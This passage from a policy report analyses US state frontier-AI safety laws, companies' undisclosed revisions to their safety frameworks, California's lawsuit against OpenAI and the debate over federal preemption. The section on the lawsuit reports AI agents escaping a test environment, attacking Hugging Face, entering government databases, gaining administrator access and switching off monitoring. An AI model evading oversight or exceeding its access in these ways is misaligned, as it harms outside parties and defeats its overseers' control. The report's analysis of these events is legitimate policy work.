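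The eight revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes, and the explanations did not adequately identify 252 of them (64%). For 134 of these, the explanation mentioned the general subject but left out what had changed or in which direction, and for the other 118 it gave no usable hint. By the same test, Anthropic failed to identify 58 of the 86 changes in version 3.0 of its policy, despite publishing more than 14,000 words about the revision. One of those 58 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

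Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52% of the improvements.

There is no sign that SB 53 led companies to identify a larger share of their changes. Companies failed to identify 60% of changes in three revisions completed before the act took effect and 67% in five completed afterwards. The sample is far too small to show that the law made anything worse, and the later group includes Naver, a South Korean company to which the act may not apply. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%, which gives little support to the fear that the threat of fines would make companies abandon firm promises faster.

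Individual revisions are more revealing than the totals:

- Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now does so at least every twelve, and described the change as aligning "with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a yearly review, so here a legal minimum seems to have pulled a voluntary promise down.
- Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model, and said so openly. It still promises not to deploy such a model unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The same revision added 57 commitments.
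- xAI had set a numerical limit on how often its systems could give dishonest answers in a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk.

The xAI revision is the hardest to reconcile with the law. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no published explanation for any of them. SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification, so this appears to be a breach, but the act does not define "material modification", and California would first have to show that this document was the framework xAI used to comply. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law.

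Zhu's figures also need some caution because one person designed the study and made the final judgements, while AI models from Anthropic did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks. The models' results agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed, but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The claim that companies disclose most changes poorly is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

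Zhu proposes requiring a company to list every material change to its framework and the direction of each change, or to publish a marked-up copy of the old text. This would take little work, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions, though not for version 3.0. The rule would not stop a company from weakening its framework, but it would make Illinois's audits more useful, because an auditor who sees only the current framework will treat every earlier weakening as the normal standard.

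### California sues OpenAI

The most serious test of state enforcement so far arose from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a security test on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of AI agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July and later called the attack a "warning shot".

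State officials first asked for information. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of attorneys general that called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). On 16 September OpenAI published a policy on disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

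Bonta sued OpenAI two months later, on 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first suit by any state over the cyberattacks.

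The state makes two main legal claims. The first is public nuisance, which lets governments act against conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, and that it interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations. The second is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping before the attack.

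Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. The state alleges that in others, agents entered foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October admission that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

In the complaint, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" during the investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

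California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. It also wants the company to pay financial penalties and give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, and would continue to do so.

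California still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI accepts that its models attacked Hugging Face. It has not accepted that it knew its safeguards were inadequate, deceived the public or obstructed an investigation, and the case depends largely on those points. OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out may weaken, since Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

### Why the state relied on general law

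CBS News, Reuters and the Associated Press report claims under nuisance and consumer protection law, and none mentions a claim under SB 53. The act could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices and California could use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under that law.

Bonta's main accusation is that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. General law fits that accusation better than SB 53, which contains no duty to test carefully. To win under SB 53 alone, California would have to show something narrower, such as a breach of OpenAI's own framework, a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a qualifying incident. A failure to report would be hard to prove for the attack on Hugging Face, because of the act's condition about injury. The behaviour of the agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI comes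 closer to meeting the act's definition of deception, but California would also have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

The remedies differ as well. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law and $1 million under SB 53. Eighty violations of the Unfair Competition Law would therefore cost $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the total could be far larger if the court treats each misled customer as a separate violation. The more important request is for an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would affect the company's conduct more directly than a fine for inadequate paperwork.

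States do not need a frontier AI law to sue developers over harm to chatbot users. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs brought such a suit against OpenAI. It also alleged deceptive practices and a public nuisance, and sought to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states sued in October over similar harms.

California also has some power over OpenAI that it lacks over other developers, such as Google and Meta, because it supervises charities and OpenAI began as one. In September 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general told the company that its charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that obligation, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Bonta later approved OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that included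 an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a POLITICO report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The suit is therefore good evidence that a state can still act against a frontier developer after the federal government has withdrawn its requirements. It is much weaker evidence that SB 53 is useful, since California could have brought most of the same case without it. General law is also a poor substitute for what Order 14110 required, because it gave California no routine reports before the July attack, and Bonta began his formal investigation only afterwards. SB 53 may still help such cases indirectly, by making companies publish detailed promises that a court can compare with what they did.

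### What California can find out

Enforcing these laws requires people who understand the technology. In late 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The plan was a sensible start, but it suggests that his office had little specialist capacity shortly before SB 53 took effect.

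The OpenAI case shows that enforcers need information as well as expertise. Bonta says he does not know the full extent of the incidents because the company has not answered his questions. Some of the evidence he cites comes from OpenAI's own publications, and his office has asked the public for information. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A better-staffed office would have read the evidence faster but would still have depended on others to supply it.

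SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from internal use were meant to supply some of this information. Nobody outside the company has to verify them, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the danger. The paper argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a company's public framework creates a written record that can later be used against it. That argument assumes someone will eventually discover the truth, which happened in the Hugging Face case only after an attack on another company.

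The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised summary of incident reports is due in 2027. So few companies are subject to the law that even a simple count would be informative. If the count is close to zero for a year in which Bonta alleges 80 incidents at one company, either the definition of a reportable incident is probably too narrow or companies are not reporting what they should, though the summary may not let outsiders tell which. The California Department of Technology will also begin reporting annually on whether the law's thresholds still capture the right models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that more efficient training could produce risky models below the current cutoff.

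California officials also have a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI and Anthropic. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, and half of it was linked to the two companies. The boom helped turn a multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. Even so, Bonta sued one of the companies and examined the other.

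## How Congress could displace state AI laws

California's suit against OpenAI is based on state law, as are all the requirements that California, New York and Illinois place on frontier developers. Congress can preempt any of these laws, making them unenforceable by passing a federal law that displaces them. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A preempted law remains on the books, and the state can generally enforce it again if Congress later repeals the federal statute.

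### Forms of preemption

Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption from a statute that doesn't mention state law. They find field preemption where federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, as the Supreme Court did for nuclear safety. They find conflict preemption where a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or where the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

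Express preemption clauses differ in how much they let states regulate. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than federal law does, while floor preemption bars them only from requiring less. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, ceiling preemption would override a state's 24-hour deadline. Floor preemption would leave that deadline in force and override only weaker rules, such as California's 15-day deadline.

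A moratorium stops states from regulating AI without putting a federal rule in place of theirs. This is the worst outcome for anyone relying on state law as a hedge, because it removes the backup when the federal requirement is already gone.

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is none of these, so a president can use one to override state law only where Congress or the Constitution has already given him power over the subject. Agency regulations can also preempt state law, but only within the powers a statute gives the agency. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against Executive Order 14365 and every later attempt to preempt without a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).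 The administration evidently recognizes the limit too, because it has repeatedly asked Congress for a law.

### Bans with nothing in their place

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted their frontier laws, so the moratorium would have blocked all three in advance. It also threatened laws with much wider appeal, such as those on chatbots that harm children. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts.

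Republican leaders tried again that autumn. On 18 November House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said his party was considering putting a ban on state AI laws in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Trump called for the same thing that day, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Many lawmakers think Congress has to pass the defence bill, so members often attach measures to it that might fail alone.

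By then SB 53 had been enacted and was due to take effect within weeks, so the ban would have removed an existing safety law. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that it would do so "without putting any federal guardrails in place". The group credited the summer's defeat to an alliance that included Democrats, social conservatives and parents' rights groups. Moving the ban to another bill gave none of them a reason to change sides, and this attempt also failed.

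### Federal rules in exchange

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which at least implied that some federal rule would replace the state ones. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But the framework had no legal force, and Congress still had to write a bill that could pass.

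On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would have kept their general laws and their power to regulate what happens after a company deploys a model.

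According to Trahan's office, the draft would affect California's AB 2013, under which developers must describe in public what data they trained their models on. It would also affect parts of SB 942, a California law on watermarks for AI content. The office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that critics could not see how this differed from abolishing them.

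In return, the draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and carry out a framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire a licensed auditor every six months. CAISI would have licensed the auditors, with $300 million in funding over three years. Unless Congress renewed them, these duties would have expired with the freeze, and states could have enforced their own laws again.

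Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft within hours. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would use the freeze to attack state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

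The draft was also too large to advance as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. In July, the House Science Committee approved the parts sent to it, but they had not reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

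Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It is stricter than any of the state laws in several respects. A developer that has good reason to believe someone has stolen a model's weights must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. The same deadline applies to any loss of control over a model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

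The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger persists. A company that defies an order risks a penalty of $10 million per violation per day.

The penalty for other breaches is up to $1 million per violation per day. Smaller frontier developers can be fined too, which the state acts don't allow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

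The bill would not restore everything that the federal government dropped in 2025. Companies would still not have to tell anyone in advance about a large training run or disclose where their computing clusters are. The bill also lacks the whistleblower protection that the June draft included.

### The word "new"

Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, the clause has no expiry date.

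The bill exempts general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's nuisance and unfair-competition claims against OpenAI could probably continue. It also exempts laws on protecting minors and on what state governments buy. Its disclosure provision covers only disclosure "by a developer", which suggests that California and Illinois could keep protecting employee whistleblowers.

The bill doesn't define "new", and what happens to the three state acts depends on its meaning. If it refers to time, states could enforce the obligations they had already created when the bill became law, but could not add more. If it refers to content, an obligation would be new if it goes beyond what the federal act requires, so a state could keep a copy of a federal duty but nothing stricter.

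The time-based reading is more natural, but under it the clause would not cover the laws it is said to target. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which governors had signed before the bill appeared. A court need not follow a summary from a sponsor's office. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court said that judges should read an express preemption clause by its plain wording, without presuming that state law survives, but that approach helps little when the wording has two meanings.

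On either reading, the bill would block New York's AI office from later using its rulemaking power to require notice of large training runs, because that duty would be new in both time and content.

### Would Illinois's audits survive?

Illinois's audit duty is a good test because the FRONTIER Act has two of its own. The first requires an audit of whether a company follows its framework. The second requires an audit of whether the very largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate, which only auditors licensed by Commerce can perform.

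| | Illinois SB 315 | Federal compliance audit | Federal licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
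| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the act | Compliance with the company's own framework | Whether safeguards keep risk at an acceptable level |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence to an auditor with capacity |

If Congress passed the July text in March 2027, only the word "new" could save Illinois's audits, which clearly fall within the subjects that section 9(b) covers. If "new" refers to time, Illinois can argue that its legislature created the audit duty in 2026. A developer could reply that the duty binds no one until 2028, so it was still to come when the federal act passed. Illinois probably has the better argument, since its law already existed and needed no further vote.

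If "new" refers to content, Illinois could keep most of its audit requirement, because most of it duplicates the federal one, but would lose the rest. It could not make auditors check compliance with its transparency rules, because the federal compliance audit covers only the framework. It also could not require an audit from a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, because the federal act would not require one.

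On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a different proposal. Broadband Breakfast's account of the EPIC campaign describes it as floor preemption, which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal bill and displace weaker ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month, and the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trahan had not yet published the full text.

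Illinois's audit requirement would be more likely to survive under a federal floor, but it could still be displaced. The state requires an audit of the company with $600 million in revenue and the federal bill doesn't, so the state law is clearly more protective in that case. But the federal bill requires the largest developers to undergo a yearly audit and a thorough assessment every six months, so a court could find the Illinois audit weaker for them and set it aside.

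The answer also depends on what the court compares. If it compares the laws as a whole, it has to decide whether the Illinois act's whistleblower protections, which the July bill lacks, matter more than the bill's provision for emergency orders, which the Illinois act lacks. Comparing one requirement at a time is easier, but it leaves companies with a mixture of state and federal duties, which is what the industry wants to avoid.

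By default, the courts would decide, most likely after a developer refused an audit and Illinois sued. Congress could instead give the decision to an agency. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 preserves state financial privacy laws that give consumers greater protection, and lets a federal agency determine which ones do. In the FRONTIER Act, the obvious candidate would be the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. Giving the Under Secretary that power would let an administration opposed to state AI laws decide which of them survive.

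Trahan's outline, as reported, also leaves open what happens to a state law that is exactly as protective as the federal one. This matters more for a hedge than for other laws, because a hedge is meant to duplicate the federal rule. If the federal law displaces equally protective state laws, a state has nothing to enforce when a later administration neglects the federal duty. Congress could prevent this by preserving state laws that are "at least as protective".

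If Illinois kept its audits under either version, the burden on companies might still be small, because the act's clause on designated federal standards could let one audit satisfy both governments. The state would mainly keep the right to require its own audit if the federal one ended.

### Whether a federal ceiling could protect more

The usual argument for a single national standard is that complying with many state laws is expensive. Schruers says that preemption is not an end in itself and that companies need "a harmonized national approach". This argument is weaker for frontier developers than for most AI companies, because the three state acts already share most of their text. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the acts as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach called "reverse federalism".

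A better argument for preemption is safety. The state acts have gaps. For example, they require developers to report stolen weights only when the theft causes injury. A federal law that closed these gaps could protect people better even if it barred states from going further. It would also bind developers nationwide, and they would report to a government that can check their reports against intelligence. Someone who cares only about the level of protection should prefer a strong federal ceiling to three weak state laws.

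A statute would also be sturdier than Biden's order, since no president could cancel the FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties without Congress.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposes the bill, objects that preemption would never expire and that it would take effect at once, while the market for federal auditors would take years to build. The bill's dates support the objection about timing. Commerce has 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and developers have a year to publish a framework. If section 9(b) displaces the state acts entirely, California would lose the power to hold companies to their frameworks up to a year before the federal government gained it.

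An administration could also weaken the act without repealing it. Developers don't need a licensed assessment until a year after Commerce first licenses an auditor with room for new clients, so the requirement never takes effect if Commerce licenses no one. The bill requires Commerce to write licensing rules within 180 days, but agencies often miss such deadlines. Commerce may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, exempting companies from the act, but it cannot lower them. After a licensed assessment, a company only has to describe its response to the auditor's recommendations, unless Commerce makes corrections compulsory.

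The bill's enforcement rules partly address this and are in effect a hedge inside the federal statute. State attorneys general can opt in to receive federal incident reports and can sue companies that break the federal act. However, they must opt in under regulations that Commerce may write but doesn't have to, and if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case has to wait. If the federal government wrote those regulations and then did nothing, states could still act, but a government that wanted to obstruct them would have several ways to do it.

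Butler instead proposes that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally, leaving courts to resolve any direct conflicts. This would keep the benefits of federal power and the backup of state law, though with some duplication. The FRONTIER Act would come close if it kept its existing duties and set a floor that left equally strong state laws in place. Under the July text, states would give up their own rules for federal ones that depend heavily on whoever runs the Commerce Department, which is a bad exchange for anyone worried about another policy reversal.

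Neither version is likely to pass soon. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Republicans had tried to use the defence bill against state laws a year earlier. This time the bill became part of a different AI dispute, and Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties wanted it to restrict chip exports to China.

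From January, a Democratic House can block a federal ceiling on state AI rules. Trump could still veto a federal floor, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. At the debate on 1 December, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that one would. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Until Congress acts, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on schedule, and the administration will have to oppose them without a federal statute that overrides them.

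## Executive pressure on states without a statute

A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can discourage states from passing or defending one by having the Justice Department sue, telling agencies to withhold grants and publicly naming the laws he dislikes. A legislator who expects a long court case or a loss of federal money may weaken a bill or drop it, so a threat can work even if a court would reject the action threatened. Trump turned to this method in December 2025, after two attempts to ban state AI laws failed in Congress.

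### What the order set in motion

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, assigning tasks to four parts of the federal government. The order's stated justification, published in the Federal Register, is the need to check "the most onerous and excessive laws" until Congress sets a national standard.

The Justice Department had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026.

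The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include at least those laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and those that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure duties, so they could have fallen into the second category.

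Two other measures depended on the list. States on it would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a federal fund for extending internet access, but could still receive money for building networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would then have 90 days to begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

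Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, reviewed the results in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) on 22 June. Only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Commerce had published neither the list nor the notice on broadband money, so the FCC's 90 days had not begun. In June, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was on an official list, and no state could have lost broadband money for having a law on one. It is unclear whether Commerce has published the list since.

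On 19 February two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, had asked Commerce to list the RAISE Act along with Colorado's AI Act, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) gives the same two acts as examples of the "woke" state laws the administration cites to argue against state regulation. The RAISE Act has no rules on bias, so the label fits New York's politics better than it fits the act. The executive order names only Colorado's act.

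The order also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it received the money. During that period, the law would be no more useful as a hedge than if the state had repealed it.

### Which constitutional arguments could reach a frontier law

The order's first suggested ground for a lawsuit is that a state law burdens interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not obstruct that trade even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and outside firms alike is still invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

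The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that recent state proposals may be vulnerable on this ground. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California regulates that training, customers in Texas get a model made under rules they had no vote on.

The best reply is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The Supreme Court rejected the farmers' challenge, and all nine justices refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. The justices disagreed about Pike balancing, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Three doubted that judges could weigh the farmers' costs against California's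 moral aims, but four would have let the farmers try to prove that the burden was excessive.

A Pike challenge to SB 53 is therefore possible but weak. The act applies equally to developers inside and outside California, requires mainly paperwork from them, and is meant to protect residents' lives. Companies can also reuse most of that paperwork in New York and Illinois. The challenge would be stronger if ten more states passed incompatible versions.

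The compelled speech argument is more dangerous. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a company to disclose plain facts about a product, but much stricter when it makes the company give its views on a contested subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied the stricter test to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and held that Elon Musk's company X would probably win its challenge.

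Developers must publish their frontier AI frameworks, which also contain opinions, such as which capabilities are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable. California could answer that it is asking about product safety, and that each company chooses its own thresholds and need not endorse the state's view. Incident reports are easier to defend because they are factual and go to officials in confidence.

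If a court struck down only the duty to publish, California would keep its incident reports and confidential risk summaries, which most resemble the old federal reports, but it would probably lose the power to hold companies to their frameworks.

The Justice Department based its argument against Colorado on equal protection. The Fourteenth Amendment generally bars a state from treating people differently by race or sex without a very strong reason. The department's theory is that if a state penalises a company whose hiring software rejects more applicants from one group than another, the company will adjust its results by race or sex to avoid the penalty, and the state will have caused that discrimination. Colorado's act also exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity, which made it easier to attack.

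Defenders of such laws reply that a company can often correct a biased system without favouring anyone, for instance by dropping an irrelevant criterion. Federal employment law has also long restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects. This dispute does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither regulates discrimination.

The federal government can use grant conditions against a state law without proving that the law is invalid. Congress may attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly, relates them to the programme's purpose and leaves states a real choice. An agency can add only the conditions Congress has authorised. The order tries to connect AI with broadband by having Commerce explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape" threatens AI applications that need fast networks.

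A state could reply that Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 to get people online and attached no condition about AI laws. It could add that the Senate's version of the 2025 moratorium used broadband money to pressure states, and that senators voted overwhelmingly to remove it. Commerce could apply the condition to any law it calls onerous, including a frontier safety law, but the law would stay in force unless the state gave in.

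The FCC's part of the order is the closest match to the frontier laws, because it concerns reporting and disclosure by AI developers, but the commission's authority to override state laws is doubtful. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 appeals court decision overturning the FCC's attempt to override North Carolina and Tennessee laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks. If the FCC could not displace state laws on broadband, it would have trouble displacing state laws on how companies develop AI.

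### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed the policy statement the order had called for. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

The theory is that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly distorts its answers to serve an ideology deceives its customers. Under this theory, a company cannot obey a state law that requires such distortion without breaking federal law. The FTC (2026) said in its announcement that Colorado's act appeared to require such distortion, and that federal law implicitly overrides such an act wherever the two conflict.

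Jung (2026) had answered the argument five months earlier in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. Section 5 contains no preemption clause, and it leaves so much room for state consumer protection law that every state has its own, so the only possible basis is conflict preemption. Courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear, and Section 5 is written in general terms. Jung concludes that the FTC would have to issue a formal rule, which takes much longer than a policy statement.

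Another objection comes from the FTC's own proposal. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company can avoid deception by clearly and repeatedly disclosing that its system puts other objectives ahead of users' requests. A company in Colorado could then have complied with both governments by following the state law and disclosing that it was doing so. EPIC (2026) also told the commission that obeying a consumer protection law is not a deceptive practice.

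In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) found almost no serious argument for preemption in the FTC's statement. He thinks it does more to expand federal power over AI companies, because the same reasoning could cover customers' expectations about privacy or data security. The digital rights group EFF (2026) warned that the statement's vagueness would let officials put improper pressure on developers.

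The theory would not apply to SB 53 even if courts accepted it, because the act doesn't tell a company what its model may say. A developer might, under its framework, make a model refuse requests for help with hacking, but Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) points out that the proposal does not prohibit limits that prevent cyberattacks. Public comments closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported afterwards that the FTC had given no date for a final version.

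### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's repeal of its 2024 AI Act is the administration's best evidence that pressure works. The act regulated AI used in important decisions about people, such as in jobs, loans and healthcare, and required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". It was not a frontier safety law, and its repeal removed nothing that Biden's order had required.

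Musk's company xAI sued in federal court on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's AI act. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. That same day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement act on 14 May.

The new law is weaker. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, a Stateline story in Westword, reports that legislators repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination and focused instead on technology that produces "consequential decisions". Moriarty adds that the replacement uses existing federal and state civil rights laws to judge whether a system is biased.

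Jung counts the case as the task force's first win. It was a win in that Colorado stopped defending the act, but no court had decided whether the act was constitutional. The state also lost little from the pause, because the act was not due to take effect until 30 June.

Colorado officials had wanted to change the act long before xAI sued. Polis signed it in 2024 with public reservations and asked legislators to improve it. In 2025 they could not agree on how, so they postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. Colorado's regular legislative session ends in May, so even without the lawsuit, legislators who wanted a new law before the June deadline had to pass it that spring.

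The lawsuit probably helped those who wanted a weaker law and made a deal more likely. Until April, the old act would have taken effect on 30 June if the talks failed, which gave its supporters some power to demand a strong replacement. After the court blocked enforcement, they could no longer count on the act taking effect. Even without the lawsuit, though, Colorado would quite possibly have replaced the act that spring.

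### Utah, and the states that went ahead

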